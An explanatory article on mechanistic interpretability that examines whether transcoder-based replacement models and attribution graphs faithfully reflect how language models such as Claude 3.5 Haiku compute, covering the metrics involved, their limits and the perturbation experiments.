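# Mechanistic faithfulness: does a replacement model compute the way the real model does?

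## What a replacement model is, and what faithfulness asks of it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which intermediate quantities a neural network computes and how they lead to one another and to its output. Large language models are hard to study this way because people write only the training procedure. Training sets the model's billions of parameters, which come without labels explaining what they do.

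In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skips Texas.

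Strictly, though, the graph shows the replacement model, a more readable stand-in that the researchers trained because the original model's neurons are hard to read. The replacement might reach "Austin" by different steps from the original, so Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the two models use the same steps.

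### The parts of a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes up through a stack of layers. No layer overwrites it; each adds something to it, so at any depth the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

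$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the two terms in the sum are what the two parts of layer $k$ contributed.

Attention carries information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes a pattern, which is a set of weights for how much each token takes from each earlier one, and it moves information according to those weights. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, moving the information is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output.

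The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its contribution to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to work out what each one stands for. This property is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

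### Building the stand-in

A transcoder gets round this by imitating an MLP with a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at once. These units are the features, and with luck each matches a concept that a person can name, such as Texas. Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). It starts with an encoder at each layer, which turns the residual stream $x^\ell$ into feature activations $a^\ell$:

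$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix is a direction, and the product measures how strongly the stream points that way. JumpReLU lets a number through unchanged if it clears a threshold and otherwise returns zero, which is why most features stay at zero on most tokens. Decoders then turn the activations into an estimate $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the MLP's output:

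$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The reconstructed MLP output at layer 3 is the sum of three terms, one each from the features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. A layer 1 feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for each MLP from layer 1 to the last.

Training pushes down two losses at once, one for reconstruction and one for sparsity:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

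The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimated and true MLP outputs, summed over layers. Every active feature adds to the sparsity penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximately counts the active features. The factor $\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \|$ is the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoders to compensate. The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$.

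Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither loss has a term that measures whether the features compute MLP outputs the way the model does. Training rewards accurate outputs from few active features, so any set of features that produces them scores well.

The per-layer transcoder (PLT), an older and simpler design, keeps only one term of the decoder sum, so features that read at a layer help to reproduce only that layer's MLP output. This makes it much smaller than the CLT. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a full set of PLTs needs 17 decoder matrices, while the CLT needs 153. The CLT's extra decoders make the graph shorter. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which pass the same concept from layer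 to layer. The CLT graph combines them all into features at layer 1.

The CLT graph is easier to read, but it may leave out part of the computation. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through successive layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does contain this mutual reinforcement, their CLT is unfaithful here.

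The case for replacing neurons has also weakened since 2025. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available PLTs and found that nearly half of the features active in later layers lined up with a single neuron in both their read and write directions. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when weaker activations were included.

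### From the replacement model to a single prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by its CLT estimate and attention running as usual. It is a working language model, but it performs worse than the original because small errors in early layers feed into later ones. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original only about half the time on test prompts.

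To study one prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the reconstruction error at each layer and token. They then hold the patterns and factors fixed and add each error back as a constant. These errors appear in the attribution graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

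The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output probability of the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the two work alike. The error terms add $y - \hat{y}$ to the transcoder's output $\hat{y}$, and $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$ for any $\hat{y}$, so even a transcoder with random weights would produce an exact match.

The match also holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues similarly that, for simplified circuits in general, agreement on a single input is very weak evidence that two algorithms are alike, because very different functions can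 pass through the same point.

What the freezing does buy is simple arithmetic. With attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and features in place of the MLPs' neurons, everything between the output of one feature and the input of another is linear. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a product, and this product is the weight of the edge between them:

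$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight from the source to the target. The virtual weight depends on the vectors that the source adds to the residual stream below the target's layer. These vectors reach the target along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and multiplying by the Jacobian matrix $J$ gives the result at the target. Each entry of $J$ is how much one number in the stream at the target changes per small change in one number where the vector was added. The virtual weight is how far the result points in the target's encoder direction.

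Suppose a Texas feature has activation 2 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If a feature for capitals adds 0.5 and an error node subtracts 0.2, the target feature's input is 0.9, and the target becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The incoming edges always sum exactly to the input. Each edge covers only a direct effect, so an indirect influence, such as that of Dallas on Austin through Texas, appears as a path of edges.

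### Same output, same activations, same mechanism

A replacement model can give the same output as the real model, have the same activations at every layer, or use the same mechanism. These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms can sort a list, and comparing the sorted lists can't show which one was used.

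In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that any test of behaviour will count two mechanisms as equally faithful if they produce the same outputs. They compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, where researchers study a convenient species to draw conclusions about the one they care about, relying on a resemblance they rarely check.

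Transcoder training requires more than equal outputs from the whole model, because the features have to reproduce the MLP's output at every layer. Olah thinks this leaves much less room for the computations to differ, just as two sorting algorithms that must hold the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. But there can still be several ways to get from input to output within one step. A layer that doubles its input and a lookup table with the doubles of 1 to 100 give identical results for every whole number in that range but differ at 101. Olah built a toy model in which a transcoder goes wrong inside a single layer, by memorising a data point that the original model treats like any other.

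Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own CLT might have learned a fundamentally different function even with zero reconstruction error on the training distribution. They hope that broad training data and layer-by-layer targets limit this, and they test for it afterwards. The layer-by-layer targets constrain a CLT less than the sorting comparison suggests, because a feature that reads at layer 1 can write directly to the output of layer 10. The activations at layer 10 may therefore be correct without depending on any computation in between.

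Sparse autoencoders, the transcoder's predecessors, did not carry this risk in the same form, because they break activations down into features without modelling how a layer produced them. Olah admits he underestimated how large a change it was to start modelling the computation. A poor breakdown of the activations may be useless for understanding what the model does with them, but a poor model of the computation can be clear and accurate on all the usual text while misrepresenting how the layer works.

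### Three readings of faithfulness

If faithfulness means having the same mechanism, we still need to define what counts as the same. Ameisen and colleagues measure this by changing something in the local replacement model, making the corresponding change in the original model, and comparing the downstream effects. The more closely the effects match, the more faithful they consider the replacement.

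On a stricter reading, a faithful replacement must take the same intermediate steps as the original. If the original computes Texas and then uses it to get to Austin, the replacement must do so too, and if the original takes no such step, the replacement must not add one. Lindsey and colleagues lean toward this reading when they reserve the term "mechanistic unfaithfulness" for indirect, multi-step effects that appear in the graph and may not exist in the underlying model.

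Faithfulness can also be read more practically, as requiring only correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Olah worries about foreign mechanisms in particular because they may generalise differently outside the training data. On this reading, that is the whole worry, so it doesn't matter whether the mechanisms match as long as the explanation never leads to a wrong prediction.

Two ways of computing 23 × 14 show how these readings differ. Repeated addition starts from zero and adds 23 fourteen times. Long multiplication computes 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230, then adds the two. Both methods give 322, and both are correct for every pair of whole numbers, so each is a perfect model of the other on the predictive reading, but not on the intermediate-steps reading. The running totals of repeated addition include 92 and 230, but no step adds those two numbers together.

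Only some perturbations distinguish the two procedures. If we add 1 to a subtotal halfway through either one, the result is 323. But changing the 23 to 24 partway through can give different results. If the change comes after five additions, the running total is 115, the remaining nine additions contribute 216, and the answer is 331. If it comes after the first partial product, long multiplication gives 92 + 240 = 332. Someone who tried only the first kind of change would have concluded that the procedures were the same.

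With a transcoder, it is at least clear where to make the corresponding change, because both models have the same residual stream and we can add the same vector to each at the same layer. But any agreement score depends on which perturbations we test and how large they are. The predictive reading of faithfulness is the easiest to satisfy, but it would not help someone who wants to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step.

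### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph can also fail by leaving out part of the computation. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph accounts for this with an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The edge is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't show why an attention head attended to that word. The head presumably did so because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph takes the attention pattern as given and so cannot show this. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model determined which year was right.

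Everything in such a graph can still be true. Error nodes are a similar gap, but they show where the explanation is incomplete. An unfaithful graph shows a specific path through sensibly labeled features that the original model does not take, and nothing in the graph marks that path as wrong. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity for a similar reason, since a needlessly complicated account of the real mechanism takes extra effort but still leads to true conclusions.

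*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since filled part of the gap by splitting each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to, but its edges are no longer linear through the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues (2025) perturb the original model to check a graph, they also hold its attention patterns fixed, so this test of faithfulness leaves out any effect the perturbation would have had by redirecting attention.

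## Output agreement, replacement score and completeness score

The simplest check on a replacement model is how often it predicts the same next token as the original. The replacement for the 18-layer research model did so about 50% of the time on a filtered set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%, which excludes tokens too easy to be informative. Because the original was right on every prompt, the replacement was also right whenever the two agreed. Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

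This is a hard test, because errors build up from layer to layer and the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations. Reconstruction error is less demanding, because researchers compute it on those same activations, so mistakes at one layer don't affect the next. It can only be interpreted alongside L0, the average number of features active per token, because reconstruction gets easier as more features are active.

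| Original model | Features in the largest CLT | Reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The errors are averaged across layers and normalised so that zero means a perfect reconstruction. Haiku's CLT leaves nearly twice as much error as the 18-layer model's, while using more than twice as many features per token (L0). The researchers partly chose these L0 values, aiming for the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. The 50% agreement is for the 18-layer model and may not hold for Haiku, where there is more error to compound.

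### Two scores for an attribution graph

The local replacement model's output matches the original model's by construction, so we can't evaluate it by output agreement. Graphs differ in how much they depend on error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this.

Both scores start from the edge weights. The researchers take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute values going into the same target, so every node's inputs sum to 1. In the earlier example, a feature received 0.6 from Texas, 0.5 from a feature for capitals and −0.2 from an error node. The absolute values sum to 1.3, so the shares are about 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. An error node that suppresses a feature therefore counts as much as one that excites it by the same amount.

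Call the matrix of these shares $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and the entries of $A^2$ are the total strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The output's row of $B$ gives the influence of every other node on the output. If the graph includes several candidate output tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

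The replacement score is the sum of that row over the input tokens. Every path traced back from the output ends at an input token or an error node, and because every node's inputs sum to 1, the total influence of input tokens and error nodes is exactly 1. The replacement score is therefore the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at an input token, if each step chooses an input with probability equal to its share.

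The completeness score gives partial credit. It looks at each node $t$ that has inputs and takes the share $\varepsilon_t$ that comes from error nodes:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the node's influence on the output, and an output node gets its own probability as its weight.

Suppose the output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node, and F takes 0.5 from an input token and 0.5 from another error node. The only route from the token to the output has strength 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.40. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and 0.8 of its input is explained, while F has weight 0.8 and 0.5 of its input is explained. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. A program that also counted tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs, and treated them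 as fully explained would give 0.79 for the same graph, so completeness scores from different software may not be comparable.

### What the published scores reward

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for two example graphs of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The PLT graph has almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

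Path length probably explains much of this gap. The replacement score multiplies shares along a path, so more influence can be lost to error nodes with each extra step. On a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. If every step kept the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLT. The match is closer than one should expect from a rough calculation that uses path lengths from another prompt. But it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mostly from shorter paths, and that it explains only slightly more at each step.

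The replacement score is a problematic measure of faithfulness because merging steps tends to raise it, and merging steps may be what made the CLT unfaithful on the Copenhagen prompt. If the original model builds up its answer over many layers, a replacement that skips those layers will tend to score higher even though it computes the answer differently.

The pattern also held when Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores over 260 prompts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores most. Adding features helped a lot too, with diminishing returns.

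Readers rarely see the whole graph, because researchers prune it first. Pruned nodes count as errors. On one acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 for 27 nodes. The simplified diagrams in the papers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score them, because they omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. A high score for a full graph therefore doesn't apply to the simplified diagram.

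*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for CLTs trained with its open-source library on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The scores are about 0.8 for replacement and about 0.95 for completeness. One example graph, for GPT-2 completing 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The CLTs explain 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Outside researchers can therefore train CLTs whose graphs leave little unexplained, but the higher scores don't mean that these CLTs are better than Anthropic's, since the models and prompts differ.

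### Why a wrong mechanism can score 1

Ameisen and colleagues class output agreement and both graph scores as measures of sufficiency, meaning whether the graph contains enough to account for the model's behaviour. They treat mechanistic faithfulness as a separate question. The graph scores can't measure it because they are computed entirely from the local replacement model. After recording the original model's activations and calculating the errors, the researchers make no further comparison with how the original computes its output.

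A CLT that reconstructs every MLP output perfectly leaves no errors, so its replacement and completeness scores are both 1, however its features produce those outputs. In one toy model, a CLT does reach perfect reconstruction through the wrong mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that keeping all the original neurons and using no transcoder also gives a replacement score of 1. The replacement score therefore doesn't distinguish the real mechanism from a perfect imitation of its outputs.

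The graph counts an error only to the extent that the output or the replacement's features respond to it. The original model's neurons may respond to part of the MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct and that its features ignore, and neither score would reflect this. This is one way a CLT can miss a quarter of the variance and still produce a graph with a completeness score of 0.95.

Other interpretability scores have a similar weakness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

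Low scores are easier to interpret. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. A low completeness score is a fair sign of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores mainly to flag prompts that the method handles badly and to track improvements in training. Draye and colleagues tried training a CLT directly on the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

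### What 98.7% agreement can rule out

Researchers sometimes infer more from output agreement than it supports. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that store facts between conversations. The task has three stages: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, and answering questions from the store. For each stage, the researchers used PLTs to find the ten features that recurred most across prompts. They then set those features to zero and compared the change in the predicted token's probability with the change from zeroing random features.

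In Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, the features for deciding what to do with a fact had a clear effect, 0.259 more than random features. The features for extracting facts and for answering questions had effects of 0.004 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. The effects of these two sets of features were clear in the 4B model. Mao and colleagues conclude that models can route memories at a smaller size than they need to handle the contents reliably.

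Mao and colleagues reject the alternative explanation that the small model's transcoders failed to isolate the relevant features. They write that decomposition quality can be ruled out as the cause because the replacement model picked the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts (148 of 150).

The paper doesn't specify whether the replacement model included error terms in the agreement test, though its method for building graphs does include them. With error terms, the match would be automatic. The agreement figure is also much higher than the 50% for Anthropic's 18-layer model, although the prompts were very different and may have been much easier.

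If the error terms were left out, agreement would show that the features are jointly enough to produce the right token, but not that the transcoder divides the computation the way the model does. A transcoder might spread the extraction of a fact over a hundred features where the model uses a few units. Its outputs would still match the model's, but zeroing any ten of those features would have very little effect. The number of features zeroed matters in the larger models. In Qwen-3 8B, the effect for extracting facts rose from 0.224 with ten features zeroed to 0.358 with a hundred.

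Mao and colleagues provide better evidence by replicating the result on Gemma-3, a different model family with separately trained transcoders. They found the same order, with routing detectable at 1B and the other two stages at 4B. The order is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one set of transcoders, though small models in both families might still be harder to decompose.

### When the measures disagree

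In Anthropic's tests, output agreement and reconstruction ranked methods in the same order. CLTs beat PLTs on every metric, and both beat the original model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. If the two measures always gave the same ranking, it would matter less which one researchers reported.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small change breaks this pattern. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. Without further adjustment the result was poor, as Anthropic had found. On Gemma 3 4B the reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the MLP outputs, so guessing the average output every time would have done better. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output:

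$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y + b$$

Here $y$ is the output of the pruned MLP, and $W_{recon}$ starts as the identity matrix, so the correction initially has no effect. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, than those of the transcoder-based replacements. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here over the next token, and is zero when they are identical. The corrected neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs substantially worse than the transcoders did. The result held across several model families.

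The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better. The usual transcoder objective covers only reconstruction and sparsity, so it would be fairer to give the transcoders the same extra training. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that adding more trained terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. This result doesn't depend on the difference in training, because all these versions were trained on both measures. It suggests that some of the differences included in reconstruction error don't affect the output.

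Suppose an MLP's output is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of size 10 that later layers ignore and one of size 1 that decides the next token. A method that captures only the larger part has a squared error of 1 out of 101, or about 1%, but predicts the wrong token, while a method that captures only the smaller part has an error of 99% and predicts the right one.

The replacement score is a reconstruction metric, and Shabalin and Piotrowski classify it as one. On 30 prompts, at practical levels of sparsity, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders, a set released by Google DeepMind, but not lower than graphs built from TopK transcoders, another common type. Someone choosing between neurons and Gemma Scope would therefore pick the transcoders based on replacement score but the corrected neurons based on KL divergence.

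Neither choice would be based on faithfulness. Neurons have the advantage of being parts of the original model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski argue separately for their faithfulness by comparing Jacobians. But the winning version also passes its outputs through a trained matrix at every layer. The original model has no such matrices, and training could use them in any way that brought the predictions closer.

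## Perturbing features in the real model

Perturbation experiments test the original model, unlike the replacement and completeness scores. Researchers change one or more features while the model processes a prompt, then compare the effect with the attribution graph's prediction. If the graph shows Texas features promoting "Austin", suppressing them should make "Austin" less likely.

The original model has no transcoder features, so researchers must perturb them indirectly. To suppress a feature, they calculate its contribution to each MLP output and subtract a multiple of that contribution from the real output. To see the effect on another feature, they apply that feature's encoder to the altered residual stream.

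### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so its effect is easy to count twice. Suppose a feature contributes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2's. If researchers subtract the feature's contribution at layer 2 and let the model run, layer 3's output already changes. If they also subtract the feature's contribution at layer 3, they remove part of that contribution twice.

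Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from an undisturbed run, choose a range of layers, and adjust the outputs in that range by the change in the feature's contribution. They then hold these outputs fixed, so the MLPs in the range cannot respond to the change. After the last layer of the range, the original MLPs run normally.

In a hypothetical chain, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the output token. A reads at layer 1, B at layer 5 and C at layer 9, and the patching range ends at layer 5. If A supplies 0.6 of B's total input of 0.9, reversing A's sign changes its contribution to −0.6, so B's input falls to −0.3 and B switches off.

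This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because the edge from A to B is a sum of direct contributions and the experiment changes exactly those contributions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the effect on B comes "for free".

The effect on C is a real test because the original MLPs between layers 5 and 9 respond to the altered stream, and nothing in the procedure makes them respond the way B does in the graph. If C and the output token change as predicted, that is evidence for the chain. The evidence is weaker if A also has a direct edge to C, because the intervention then also guarantees part of the change in C.

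Where the range ends also affects the result. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features at layer 13 and above that promote parts of the acronym. A range that covers those later features prevents them from passing the change on. As expected, suppressing "Analytics" had less effect on the output once the range extended that far.

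### Dallas, addition and rhyme

In the Dallas graph, Dallas features excite Texas features, and features for the word "capital" excite features that promote naming a capital. Both branches excite features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features into supernodes, sets of features that seem to play the same role on a prompt, and clamped each supernode to a negative multiple of its normal activation.

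Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Both results match the graph. The drop in Texas may follow automatically from suppressing "Dallas", so the drop in "say Austin" and the new answers are better evidence.

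Lindsey and colleagues then found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Suppression alone might make "Austin" less likely just by disrupting the model, but disruption would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". The swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku can use its representation of a state to choose a capital. It is less informative about the steps in between, because the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly or through other features.

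For "36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features had the opposite effect.

When the "ends in 6" features were suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. When the "ends in 9" features were suppressed, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed 9 in both cases. The experiments support two separate paths, but they don't support the explanation that the last-digit path adds the remaining digit to itself. That would account for the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

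A related experiment gives a clearer test of indirect effects. The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 is also active in some journal citations, where Haiku must infer the year from the volume number. Suppressing this feature had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the predicted year through later features. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 moved the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Constrained patching doesn't guarantee either result.

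The poems test effects over a longer distance. After a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph traces that word to "rabbit" features active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues changed the final word by steering these features at the line break, but steering them at any other token had no effect. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

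The 70% figure shows that these features can control an ending several words away, but it isn't an estimate of how often Haiku plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their CLT lacked the right features.

### How far to trust the case studies

Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. They usually perturb whole supernodes and check whether other features go up or down. The graph makes much finer predictions about how much each feature affects every other, and most of these remain untested. They also try several end layers for the patching range and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the test more likely to succeed.

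The perturbations are often very strong. Setting a feature to zero frequently changes too little, so the researchers suppress features with negative values and inject them at unusually high ones. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter barely affected the output, and they had to set it to −5 times its activation to see an effect. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues injected synonym features at six times their normal activation, though about four times was enough to change the answer.

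Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need strong interventions because each one captures only part of a mechanism. This is plausible, since many features often share a role, but they would also need strong interventions if the feature mattered less than the graph implies. And because JumpReLU activations are never negative, setting a feature to a strongly negative value may put the original model in a state that no real text produces.

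The published cases are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are success cases, which they call existence proofs. We therefore can't assume that a new graph's predictions would hold up as well. Frozen attention also limits these tests.

Lindsey and colleagues say they fixed the feature labels and groupings before measuring any perturbation. This rules out relabelling a feature to fit the result, but they could still adjust the perturbation's strength and layer. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and the patching method can't guarantee these changes. I think this is right, but an output can change as predicted through a route that isn't in the graph.

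More specific predictions would help. In a May 2026 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers compared two features that both promote the word "green". One feature's connections suggested that it concerned green as a hexadecimal colour code. They reasoned that steering it should affect the answer to a question about green's hex value. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

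### Testing the graphs systematically

Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on choosing an interesting mechanism. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature (removed its contribution) and measured how much the output distribution changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation. The advantage over direct edges suggests that the longer paths in the graph carry information about the original model.

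They then tested how features influence one another. They ablated each feature over three layers, starting at the layer where it reads, and recorded the relative change in every downstream feature. The Spearman correlation between graph influence and measured effect was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if feature pairs with more graph influence always had larger measured effects.

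Direct effects probably inflate this figure. If the target reads within the three layers, the direct effect is nearly guaranteed. A later target also receives some of the ablated feature's contribution directly, without any MLP in between. The 0.72 combines all these pairs with pairs linked only by indirect paths, so it doesn't show how large the inflation is. The test also ignores signs, so a pair counts as a good match even if one feature excites the other in the graph but suppresses it by the same amount in the original model.

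A stricter test compares the two models' whole internal states. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and measured how each model's activations changed from their unperturbed values at every later layer. They tried changing an upstream feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random vector. They consider the first the most realistic.

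One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Under the usual definition of normalised error, a prediction of no change has an error of 1. With a cosine of 0.8, the lowest possible error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so at this layer the replacement gets the size of the change about right, and most of its error is in the direction.

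The mismatch grows with each layer. The direction gets worse gradually, while the size can end up far off. For the 18-layer model, larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores. There are no equivalent layer-by-layer figures for Haiku, the model in the best-known case studies.

### Why the case studies look better

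Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful interventions. They suspect that frozen normalisation explains much of the error in size. The original model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer uses it. If a perturbation doubles the size of the stream, the original model divides by twice as much, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old value. The perturbation can then grow from layer to layer in the replacement model, whereas the original would have damped it.

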